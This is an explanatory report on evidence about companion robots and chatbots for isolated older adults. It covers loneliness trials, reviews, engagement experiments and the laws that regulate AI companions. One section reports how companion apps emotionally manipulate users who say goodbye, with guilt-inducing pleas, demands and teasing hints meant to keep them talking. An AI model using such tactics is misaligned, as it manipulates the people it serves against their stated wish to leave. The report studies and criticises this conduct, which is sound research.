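The trial also lasted only four weeks, so the robot was still new and relatives had little time to change their habits. People answered the final questionnaire when the robot was collected, so the trial did not record how they felt after it was gone, when dependence would be easiest to see.

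### Whether an operator counts as human contact

The Tokyo trial counted contact with friends, neighbours and relatives, but not with the robot's operators. At 5.5 exchanges a day, a participant had about 165 a month with the robot. If an operator wrote every reply and each exchange counted as a contact, the participant's monthly total would rise from 37 to about 200.

There is a reasonable case for including them, because a person listened to each message and wrote an answer meant for that participant. Murayama and Takase report that participants found the conversations more authentic because people, not AI, had written the replies. A 90-year-old woman said that talking to BOCCO emo was "similar to interpersonal communication" and that she found this reassuring.

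But the operator changes with the shift, and the participant cannot choose her, visit her or do anything for her in return. Their contact also ends when the service does. For measuring displacement, it makes more sense to leave operators out, because the concern is that people will lose existing relationships, and counting operators could hide that loss.

The operators matter a great deal, however, in explaining the fall in loneliness. Murayama and Takase think their findings probably apply to automated robots too, because participants described experiences similar to those in studies of such robots. But they also suggest that the human operators may have helped to reduce loneliness, in which case a robot that gets its replies from a language model could do less good. A trial could test this by giving one group the operators' replies and another group automated replies through the same robot.

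The answer also affects the economic case. A service with operators on duty all night still has to pay them, although one operator can presumably serve many people who each send a few messages a day.

### Pepper in care homes

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested Pepper, an automated humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall, in eight English care homes and one Japanese facility. Residents had up to six sessions with it over two weeks, each up to three hours long. They could talk to it, play games, listen to music or call their relatives.

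The team compared two versions of Pepper with usual care. One began with knowledge of the resident's culture, so it might raise football or the Second World War with an English resident. The other began with poorer guesses and might ask the same person about sumo. Both then learned each resident's preferences.

The researchers aimed to recruit 45 residents, according to *The CARESSES study protocol*, but only 33 completed the trial. On a scale from 8 to 32, average loneliness fell from 16.8 to 15.8 among the 23 residents with either version of Pepper and rose from 15.7 to 16.5 among the 10 without a robot. The difference was not significant (P = .29), but the trial was too small to rule out an effect.

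Emotional well-being did differ significantly, mostly because it fell sharply in the group without a robot, from 82.8 to 67.6 out of 100. With Pepper it rose from 78.8 to 82.4. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some residents may have been upset to see others receive a robot they had wanted. If so, their disappointment accounts for part of Pepper's apparent benefit. Such disappointment was less likely in Tokyo, where participants lived separately and could expect a robot later.

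### What the pooled studies found

The conclusions of reviews that combine studies like these depend heavily on which study designs the reviewers accept. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash included studies with and without comparison groups. A January 2026 review, *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, covered robots, voice assistants and chatbots. It relied on before-and-after changes because too few studies had usable comparison groups.

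Other reviewers accepted only randomised trials. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* found three that measured loneliness. Meier, Buchtova and colleagues, in *Efficacy of Technology-Based Interventions on the Reduction of Loneliness* (2026), found seven, but these covered people of all ages and included technologies other than robots. Abbott and colleagues had pooled the two early trials of the robot pets PARO and Aibo.

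The table gives effects in standard deviations, with negative numbers meaning less loneliness. On this scale, the Tokyo result is about −0.28.

| Review | Studies pooled | Effect on loneliness (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mehrabi and Ghezelbash | 19, all designs | −0.59 (−0.92 to −0.26) |
| Mehrabi and Ghezelbash | 11 without a comparison group | −0.40 (−0.64 to −0.17) |
| Mehrabi and Ghezelbash | 8 with a comparison group | −0.88 (−1.71 to about −0.04) |
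| *Autonomous conversational agents* | 10, before and after only | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents* | 3 randomised | −0.67 (−2.57 to 1.23) |
| Meier and colleagues | 7 randomised, all ages | −0.21 (−0.59 to 0.17) |
| Abbott and colleagues | 2, robot pets | −0.51 (−1.24 to 0.22) |

Mehrabi and Ghezelbash report the upper limit of the interval for the eight studies with a comparison group as 0.042, but the rest of the interval and the P value of .042 imply that a minus sign is missing.

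All the estimates favour the technology, but the last three intervals are also compatible with no effect. Results from the three trials in the AI review varied so much that their average means little. *Efficacy of relational agents for loneliness across age groups*, which pooled studies of robots and software designed to build relationships with users, found a moderate reduction in loneliness, but its authors warn about bias, small samples and short follow-up. Murayama and Takase also cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Yen and colleagues, which found that robots reduced loneliness in long-term care facilities.

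Robots did better in the studies with comparison groups, more likely because of the setting than because more rigorous tests capture their true effect, as Mehrabi and Ghezelbash suggest. Seven of those eight studies took place in nursing homes, a dementia centre or a hospital, where robots tend to do better. The hospital study, which tested a robotic cat in Turkey, found a far larger effect than the studies in people's own homes.

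The eighth study, Lim's *Effects of a cognitive-based intervention program using social robot PIO* (2023), involved people who lived alone, but they used the robot in group sessions at senior welfare centres, twice a week for six weeks. Participants had to go out and meet other people to use it, which could reduce loneliness by itself. So none of the eight studies tested a companion robot that stayed with someone at home, as BOCCO emo did.

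This difference in setting may also explain why BOCCO emo had a smaller effect than PARO in Auckland, where residents used the robot in groups. Murayama and Takase mention the setting but also suggest that Japanese people tend to suppress feelings such as loneliness. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found larger effects in Japan than in the United States, but their Japanese result comes from one study of six nursing-home residents with Aibo, so it is very weak evidence about culture.

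Study quality is another reason for caution. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash scored the studies between 14 and 21 out of 24, but only after removing questions about blinding from the checklist. In the January 2026 review, none of the 17 studies used assessors who didn't know which participants had received the technology, and only one study was rated high quality.

### How many studies measured contact, dependence or harm

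None of these reviews pooled results on human contact, dependence or harm. In the January 2026 review, none of the 17 studies measured social isolation with a validated scale, and one measured how much social support people felt they had. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash pooled only loneliness results, so their review does not show how many of the 19 studies measured anything else.

Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, looked at a broader range of outcomes in 34 randomised trials, including trials with children. They rated none at low risk of bias, and only two took place in homes or the community. Their seven outcomes, which included depression, agitation and quality of life, did not include loneliness or contact with people. They did pool results on social and communication skills, but these all came from autistic children.

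Individual trials may have collected data on contact that the reviews did not report. A reviewer could easily miss the Tokyo count, because it appears in one row of a table and the paper never discusses displacement. The Korean trial published in July 2026 also measured social isolation. The two trials covered 128 people in total, and neither lasted longer than two months.

Dependence has received even less attention. Papadopoulos and colleagues set aside time after the sessions to support any residents who felt sad or distressed at losing Pepper, but they do not report how many needed it.

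In their review, Mehrabi and Ghezelbash found signs that small studies with disappointing results were missing from the literature. They argue that this may be less worrying than it looks, because robots designed to reduce loneliness are unlikely to increase it dramatically. But the missing studies could have tested that assumption. Meier and colleagues estimate that the effect of technology in a new setting could range from a large reduction in loneliness to a moderate increase.

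Some people can also get worse without it showing in the average. In the combined Tokyo data, one person's loneliness score fell by 18 points during the time with BOCCO emo, and another's rose by 13. The robot may not have caused the rise, since a bereavement or an illness could also raise the score. Finding out would have required asking that participant what had changed during the four weeks, including whether she was seeing fewer people.

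## Trials of whether more interaction helps: LOVOT, Pleo and chatbots

Companion robots seem to reduce loneliness a little on average. If more interaction reduced it further, makers would have a good reason to set engagement goals. The best test is to randomly vary the amount or kind of interaction and keep everything else the same, but few robot studies have done this. Inoue's team varied the number of PARO sessions but looked mainly at residents' symptoms and the burden on staff. Chatbot trials are larger and better designed, but few of their participants were old or isolated.

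### An active LOVOT against a quiet one

LOVOT is a small, furry Japanese robot on wheels. It coos instead of talking and rolls up to people to get their attention. In 2025, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University registered a trial of it, NCT07102017, with 60 care-home residents aged 55 or over. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Well-being(RoSEW)* describes the original design, which randomly assigned residents to three groups.

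The first group would spend time with an active LOVOT that approached people, followed them, sought eye contact and answered voices with sounds and head tilts. The second would get the same robot in a quiet mode, in which it stayed still, purred when touched and moved its eyes slightly when someone moved nearby. Both groups would have the robot for 20 to 30 minutes a day, five days a week, for a month. The third group would have no robot and would join staff-led activities such as board games.

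According to BiotechHunter's copy of the record, most earlier studies compared a robot with no robot. In the Shanghai design, both robot groups get the same object for the same time, so any difference between them should come from the active robot's behaviour. Moyle's team used a similar method with PARO, but their switched-off seal did not respond at all, whereas the quiet LOVOT responds to touch. The Shanghai comparison therefore tests the effect of proactive interaction, in which the robot seeks people out rather than only responding to them.

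The researchers muted the quiet robot, so an advantage for the active one could come from its cooing when spoken to rather than from its approaching people. With about 20 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was very large, around 0.9 standard deviations. The short daily sessions also provide little evidence about the effects of a robot that can approach someone all day at home.

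No results from this comparison are public, and the trial may never have run in this form. The researchers planned to finish by December 2025. In November 2025, they updated the registry record, which now describes a different trial under the same number, in a community centre in Fuzhou (Syfrah, 2025). The current record omits the comparison of active and quiet robots, so someone who read only that version would not know that anyone had planned to test proactive interaction. The researchers may have changed their plans before enrolling anyone, but the earlier version listed the trial as "active, not recruiting", which normally means that participants have already joined.

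### Personalised and fixed interaction in Fuzhou

In a published protocol for the Fuzhou trial, Chang and colleagues planned to recruit 100 people aged 65 or over. Two groups use identical LOVOTs for 16 sessions of 20 minutes over eight weeks. In the personalised group, a health professional leads a "co-design ceremony" over the first two sessions, where participants choose their robot's voice and eyes. Afterwards, the professional tells participants that the robot remembers them and encourages them to give it a new "memory" at each session. In the other group, the robot has fixed settings and the professional describes it in neutral terms.

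Because session time is the same across groups, the trial tests whether encouraging attachment makes the robot more beneficial. It records engagement separately from loneliness and depression, so it could show whether the personalised group engaged more without being less lonely. The trial could not separate the effect of choosing the robot's features from the effect of what the professional says about it, since the personalised group gets both.

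The third group receives 20-minute individual visits from a health professional. This is a harder test for the robot than the Tokyo trial of BOCCO emo, whose comparison group received nothing. The registry entry lists the visits as weekly but also as 16 sessions in four weeks, so the number of visits is unclear.

The researchers also planned to measure loneliness for months after the sessions ended. A rise in loneliness then, especially in the personalised group, could be a sign of dependence. The listed outcomes do not include contact with other people, so the trial would not detect whether the robot displaced it. The script also raises an ethical problem, because the objection that robot pets deceive people is stronger when a health professional tells an older person that the robot remembers her.

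The record gives April 2026 as the completion date, but no results have appeared. Published evidence on LOVOT and loneliness remains very limited. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a pilot in which 15 single older adults became less lonely and happier after repeated interactions with the robot, but the pilot had no control group.

### Two weeks with Pleo

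Baisch and Kolling, in *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks* (2026), studied the robot dinosaur Pleo with 29 older people living in their own homes or in nursing homes. Participants recorded how much they used the robot each day. At the start and end, the researchers measured several kinds of loneliness and how far participants accepted Pleo, for example as a social companion.

Some aspects of acceptance fell over the two weeks, particularly among people with less social support. Most people also used Pleo slightly less over time, though individuals varied a lot. Changes in use were unrelated to how lonely people were. Baisch and Kolling call the result paradoxical, because lonely people are the main group these robots are for. They suggest that interacting with an artificial companion may make people more aware of their loneliness.

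Baisch and Kolling summarise the result as lower acceptance with longer use, meaning that the same people accepted Pleo less after two weeks than at the start. The result does not show that people who spent more hours a day with Pleo came to like it less than those who spent fewer.

The fall also has simpler explanations. One is that the novelty wore off, as it did for Hyodol's early users. Another is that lonelier people were more accepting at first, as Baisch and Kolling had expected, so their acceptance had further to fall once they saw that the robot was only a toy. The study had no control group, and its published summary does not report whether loneliness changed. The study gives makers little reason to expect longer use to win over a lonely person who was disappointed at first.

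### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI ran a much larger trial, which Fang and colleagues published in 2025. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of communicating (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice) with three types of conversation (open-ended, personal or non-personal).

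The researchers used a short version of the UCLA scale to measure loneliness and a questionnaire about contact with family and friends to measure socialising. They also measured emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

The assigned conditions had mixed effects. Voice at first seemed better than text for loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to be associated with less dependence. Non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence among heavy users, so limiting a chatbot to practical matters did not reliably protect people.

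The finding that drew most attention was that, in all conditions, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, socialised less, were more dependent on the chatbot and were more likely to use it problematically. At first sight, this looks like strong evidence against an engagement goal.

The comparison between heavy and light users is much weaker evidence than it looks, because participants chose how much to talk beyond the minimum. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic, so differences between those groups are probably due to the voice or topic. But differences between heavy and light users could come from whatever led some people to talk more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, as Guingrich and Graziano (2025) point out in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, so it could not show whether using one was better or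 worse than not using one.

### Why heavy users may be lonelier to begin with

The most obvious alternative explanation is reverse causation, in which loneliness leads to use. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has no effect on loneliness. Fifty of its users score 50 on the UCLA Loneliness Scale and talk to it for 20 minutes a day because they spend their evenings alone. Another 50 score 35 and talk to it for five minutes a day. The heavy users are 15 points lonelier, but limiting them to five minutes a day would not make them less lonely.

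Adjusting for loneliness at the start of the study removes part of this problem, but it does not account for events during the study. A woman whose husband dies in the second week, for example, will probably become lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more.

The bias can also make engagement look beneficial. If people stop using a robot when they are ill or depressed, the heavy users will be the ones who are doing well. The Hyodol users who most often started a chat with the doll improved the most, the opposite of the pattern in the MIT and OpenAI trial. Neither result shows what would happen if the same person used the device more.

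Following people for longer helps show which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) reports a 12-month study of adults in four Western countries. According to PsyPost, 2,149 people completed at least one of four surveys, and 979 completed all four. Their average age was 40.

The results depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. The second result supports reverse causation, in which loneliness leads to chatbot use, while the first suggests that use could also make loneliness worse. The researchers call their analyses exploratory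 and urge caution, and an unrelated event could have changed both use and loneliness.

PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports a Stanford study of more than 1,000 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. Users with small social networks who used it to make virtual friends had poor well-being. These are the users most like isolated older people, but also the most likely to have had poor well-being before they started using the app.

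### Trials that randomised the chatbot itself

Guingrich and Graziano avoided the problem by randomly assigning 183 adults either to talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they said the activity affected their relationships.

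The trial had a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.45 standard deviations, which is larger than the Tokyo robot's effect on loneliness, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm. After one and two weeks, though not after three, Replika users said they wanted company and support more than the word-game players did. Wanting company could lead someone to ring a friend, but it could be painful for a person with no friend to ring. Baisch and Kolling suggest something similar about Pleo.

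Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 students to spend two weeks exchanging daily messages with a supportive chatbot, exchanging them with a randomly chosen fellow student, or keeping a journal (abstract in beSpacific, *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). Loneliness fell among students paired with another student but not among those with the chatbot, according to Fortune (2026). The behavioural scientist Nicholas Epley told the magazine that talking to a chatbot does not give people the sense of being known by another person.

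### Warmer chatbots and growing attachment

The trial closest in purpose to the Shanghai design comes from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) randomised how strongly a chatbot was steered towards forming a relationship with the user, by adjusting the language model's internal activity while it wrote. At the warm end of the scale, its replies included jokes, claims of feelings and experiences, and expressions of personal interest in the user. At the cold end, they were formal and distant.

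The main trial involved 2,028 UK adults, who talked to their assigned version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers assigned half of them to emotional and personal topics and half to political ones. Since everyone talked for about the same amount of time, differences between the warm and cold versions cannot come from lonely people choosing to talk longer.

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People with a warm version also showed more attachment. Averaged over the month, they were 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the weeks. They were also 5.8 points more interested in AI companionship in the future. They felt better understood than people with a cold version, but that feeling declined.

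Kirk and colleagues describe this as a split between "liking" and "wanting". A maker who saw only that people kept coming back could mistake wanting for benefit. Attachment and appeal peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that level.

After a month, the warm versions had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. The measure of social health combined loneliness with contact with family and friends, and the estimated effect on it was 0.04 standard deviations in favour of the warm versions (interval −0.02 to 0.10). This is good evidence that warmth alone did not cause people to lose much human contact within a month. But 5 to 10 minutes of conversation a day could displace little human contact anyway, and the trial did not test whether warmth makes people talk for longer when they are free to do so.

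People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers think emotional conversations may have been a missed opportunity more than a direct harm. Compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, those who discussed politics all month were doing slightly better and those who discussed emotional topics were doing about the same. This evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them.

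Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants and estimated one extra case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. Those figures imply rates of roughly 25% with the warm version and 21% with the cold one. If a fifth of people show the pattern even with a cold, formal chatbot, much of it may be normal week-to-week variation. But the difference was larger when people discussed emotional topics with a warm version, and many companion robots combine the two, so it still deserves attention.

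### Companion apps that delay goodbyes

Some companion apps try to prolong conversations when users say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six apps replied to these goodbyes. For each app, a language model played the user in 200 short conversations, announcing at the end of each that it was leaving.

In five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user from leaving. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving, and others hinted at something interesting still to come. The sixth app, Flourish, never used these tactics, so chatbot makers can evidently avoid them. Flourish focuses on well-being and, unlike the others, sold no premium extras at the time.

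De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read the same manipulative replies, or a neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows the averages, and an asterisk marks a rating significantly higher than the neutral reply's.

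| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Asks why the user is leaving so soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70* |
| Demands an answer first | 55 | 1.5 | 60* |
| Pretends to hold the user back | 63 | 1.6 | 74* |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |

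All five tactics kept people longer than the ordinary farewell did. People stayed mainly because they were curious or annoyed. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed, so the extra time is poor evidence that users valued it. In a sample of 250 people who wrote back, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely, some reassuring the chatbot.

Hinting at one more thing to say was the most effective tactic and the one that users minded least. It kept people about 80 seconds longer but did not make them more likely to want to quit. Makers therefore cannot rely on complaints or cancellations to learn when they have gone too far, and an A/B test that rewarded longer conversations would favour the hint.

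Guilt did not explain why people stayed, but participants had known the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and De Freitas and colleagues note that guilt usually depends on a close relationship. The result therefore does little to rule out guilt as an effect of Hyodol's greeting, which the owner may have heard every day for a year. In a third experiment, the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so at least that tactic does not need a long relationship.

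Participants also left because the researchers told them their time was up, and someone who needs to catch a bus may be harder to delay. A single 80-second delay is not a serious harm, but it would matter more if a robot delayed its owner every time they got up to go out.

### What applies to robots for isolated older people

ElliQ and Hyodol now use language models to generate some of what they say, so they could show the same behavior that these experiments found. Unlike an app, a robot can also detect when someone stands up or puts on a coat, and so could try to keep them there before they say goodbye. Closing an app ends its attempts to keep the user, but a robot is still in the living room when its owner comes back. None of the experiments examined how companion robots respond to farewells, so it is unknown whether any robot uses these tactics.

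The main results on well-being apply less directly to isolated older adults. The average age was 34 in the Replika trial and 42 in the farewell experiment, and most participants presumably had someone else to talk to. Half an hour with a chatbot could replace time they would have spent with a friend, but for an 85-year-old who speaks to nobody on most days, it is more likely to replace silence or television.

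Her risk of dependence could be higher, though, because she has nothing else to turn to if the robot breaks or the company closes. The chatbot trials cannot be used to estimate this risk, because they lasted at most four weeks and most set a short daily session, while a robot at home is available all day for years.

In the student trial, a randomly chosen stranger reduced loneliness more than a chatbot designed to be an ideal friend. Many older people cannot text easily, and some agencies have no volunteers. But when an agency that does have volunteers is considering a robot, it is fairer to compare the robot with a regular telephone partner than with nothing.

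Trials with older people do not yet show whether more interaction helps. The eight studies in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* included 611 people and lasted 2 to 12 weeks. Sessions ranged from once a week to daily and from about 20 minutes to an hour. Comparing studies that had frequent sessions with those that had less frequent ones would not answer the question, because they also differed in device, country and setting.

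A company with robots already in people's homes could run a better test by randomly setting some robots to start three conversations a day and others to start 20, while letting everyone talk to their robot as much as they liked. If, after six months, the people whose robots started 20 conversations were less lonely than the others and saw as many people, there would be a good case for the extra conversations.

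## Laws that limit engagement goals in AI companions

Lawmakers have begun to regulate AI companions before trials have shown whether more interaction helps people. A law can require disclosure, such as telling users they are talking to a machine. It can also restrict the purpose of a design, such as making users dependent, or prohibit an outcome, such as serious harm. Of the four laws compared here, only China's restricts purpose for adult users, so it is the only one that applies directly to an engagement goal.

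| Law | In force since | What it regulates for adults | Would it cover ElliQ? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's interim measures | 15 July 2026 | Purpose, disclosure and some outcomes | Probably, if offered in China | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), or an order to stop the service |
| New York's AI companion law | November 2025 | Disclosure and response to suicidal statements | Almost certainly | Up to $15,000 a day |
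| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Response to suicidal statements, and disclosure if users could be misled | Almost certainly | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | 2 February 2025 | Outcome | Yes, if offered in the EU | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |

### China's ban on dependence as a goal

Five Chinese government bodies issued rules on human-like AI services on 10 April 2026. Article 10 forbids providers from offering services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing addiction and dependence, according to the full Japanese translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 8 bars providers from pandering to users so much that the users become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer. Article 8 seems to require some harm, whereas a provider could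 breach Article 10 just by setting the goal.

Other articles require providers to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and to repeat this prominently when they notice signs of over-dependence. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must also remind users to watch the time. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) ties this reminder to signs of dependence, but the translated text applies it to all users. Xinhua (2026) reported that platforms must limit excessive use, though for adults the text requires only the reminder.

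When users ask to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. This would rule out the tactics that De Freitas and colleagues found companion apps using when users say goodbye, at least once the user has clearly asked to stop. A provider that plans to close its service must also warn users in advance, which would give people who depend on a robot some time to prepare.

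The rules cover AI services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating and offer the public continuing emotional interaction. They do not mention robots, but they include interaction by voice, so they would probably cover a robot like ElliQ. PARO imitates a seal, so the rules probably would not apply to its cries for attention, though they might restrict the same plea made in words.

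A forbidden purpose is hard to detect. Providers must send regulators a safety assessment before they launch a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers users' ages, how long they use the service and how the provider protects older people. Long hours of use might prompt questions but would not show the developer's aim. The reward function or an internal sales target would be better evidence, and providers must cooperate with inspections. Even then, a company that rewarded its software for minutes of conversation could say its goal was to relieve loneliness.

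Some large companies changed their products before the rules took effect. Quartz (2026) reported that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to withdraw tools for creating personalised AI companions. The fines are small for companies of that size, so an order to stop the service is the more serious threat. No companion robot maker is publicly known to have been penalised.

### A grandchild doll under the Chinese rules

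The first draft of China's rules on human-like AI services was stricter about older users than the final version. Article 13 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) would have prohibited services that simulate an older user's relatives or other people with a specific relationship to the user. The final rules ban virtual relatives and partners only for minors. For older users, they require providers to offer guidance on healthy use, display risk warnings prominently and respond promptly to requests for help.

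The draft's ban on simulating a relative might have made it illegal to offer older people in China a grandchild doll like Hyodol, depending on how the ban was read. On a narrow reading, it covered imitations of real people, such as a copy of the user's dead husband or a fake grandson who asks for money, so a doll with its own name and character would have been legal. On a broad reading, it covered any character presented as family, including the doll. The narrow reading fits the wording better because the draft refers to the user's own relatives, but the broad one makes more sense if the drafters wanted to prevent dependence.

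The final rules allow the doll, but Article 10 still applies to its script. A regulator who objected to the greeting "I waited for you all day" would have to show that the company aimed to make users dependent or to replace their social contact. The company could answer that it wanted older people to feel needed, but this would be much less convincing if it had kept the greeting after learning that users were staying at home because of it.

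Dropping the ban was probably right because, read broadly, it would have outlawed even a grandchild doll that never complained about being left alone.

### New York's reminder and its new rules for minors

New York's law does not restrict how much a companion can encourage adults to use it. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) reproduces the text, which gives operators two duties. They must have a protocol for detecting suicidal statements and referring users to a crisis service. They must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (but no more than once a day) and at least every three hours during a continuing interaction.

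The law applies to a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, which can be platonic. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), the system must do three things: remember past interactions to personalise later ones and keep the user engaged, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. ElliQ adapts to its user and talks about the user's health and daily life. Asking how the user slept is not clearly a question about emotion, but ElliQ also alerts relatives to changes in mood, so it very likely asks about feelings too. ElliQ fits none of the exemptions, which cover customer service, tools for efficiency or research, and internal business use.

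The law covers only systems that meet all three conditions, so a maker could avoid it by designing a robot that doesn't meet one. A robot that didn't ask unprompted questions about emotions would start fewer personal conversations, which might reduce over-engagement. But its maker would then have no duty under this law to respond when a user spoke of suicide.

The three-hour reminder suits an app that someone uses for a whole evening better than a robot that speaks briefly throughout the day. Few ElliQ users would reach three hours, and China's two-hour reminder has the same weakness. The daily notice would apply to ElliQ. A plain statement each morning that it is a machine would satisfy the requirement, but its occasional jokes about being one probably would not.

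New York's attorney general enforces the law, and Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* notes that it gives users no explicit right to sue. An isolated older person is unlikely to report a missing reminder, but an investigator could easily test a robot by setting it up, waiting for the daily notice and then making a suicidal statement.

A second New York law goes much further, but lawmakers wrote it to protect children. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026). The bill text from the New York State Senate shows that these include flattery, unprompted questions about emotions, the use of personal information from earlier sessions, and any other feature that simulates companionship and that the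 attorney general identifies by regulation. ElliQ would hardly be a companion without these features.

The law could still affect older people. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) reports that the ban also applies to users whose age the company has not checked, so an 84-year-old could come under the children's rules. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that companies must offer several ways to verify age, at least one of which does not require government identification. Verifying age should be easy in a state programme that gives robots only to older people, although the company may have to repeat the agency's check.

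### The engagement clause that California dropped

California came close to restricting engagement goals for everyone. The July 2025 version of its companion chatbot bill, SB 243, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion Chatbots* (2025) describes this version, which would also have required independent audits and a reminder every three hours for all users.

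The engagement clause was gone by September. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243* (2025) shows that amendments that month also removed the audits and the regular reminders for adults, and exempted video games and smart speakers. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, withdrew its support. A coalition led by the industry group TechNet still opposed the bill, arguing that terms such as meeting "a user's social needs" were too vague.

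The dropped clause would have applied to ElliQ's practice of starting a second interaction as soon as the user responds to the first. But it was too broad for companion robots. It would also have covered a robot that greets someone who has not spoken for two days, because the greeting encourages more engagement, and one that repeats a medicine reminder, because the repetition encourages a higher response rate. The committee's analysis at one point described the clause as covering "excessive" engagement, which would have been a better test if the law had defined "excessive".

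California's enacted law tracks New York's requirements "fairly closely", according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, but it does less for an older person with a robot. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires operators to tell adults that they are talking to AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. Few reasonable people would mistake ElliQ, which looks like a lamp, for a person. Someone with dementia might believe that a human was speaking through it, but the test does not account for dementia. Operators must always give minors the disclosure and remind them every three hours to take a break.

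ElliQ very probably counts as a companion chatbot, because it gives human-like replies and sustains a relationship. The law exempts a stand-alone voice assistant only if it neither sustains a relationship nor gives replies likely to stir emotion. A kitchen speaker that sets timers would be exempt. ZwillGen concludes that the law covers any AI system that can meet a user's social or emotional needs.

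Operators must publish their protocol for responding to suicidal statements and, from July 2027, report each year how many crisis referrals they made. These reports will not show whether people are becoming dependent. Users can sue only if a violation injured them. According to the July analysis, a worsening mental health condition could qualify, but a missing notice alone would not. A daughter whose mother had stopped seeing friends would have no claim under SB 243 unless the company had also broken one of the law's specific duties.

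California returned to the subject in September 2026 with bills that include limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Those bills are also meant to protect children.

### Enforcement under general consumer law

No publicly known case under either state's companion law involves a robot. State attorneys general have so far relied mainly on broader laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. Kentucky's 2026 suit against the maker of Character.AI was the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Levy reported that eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in October 2026, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults.

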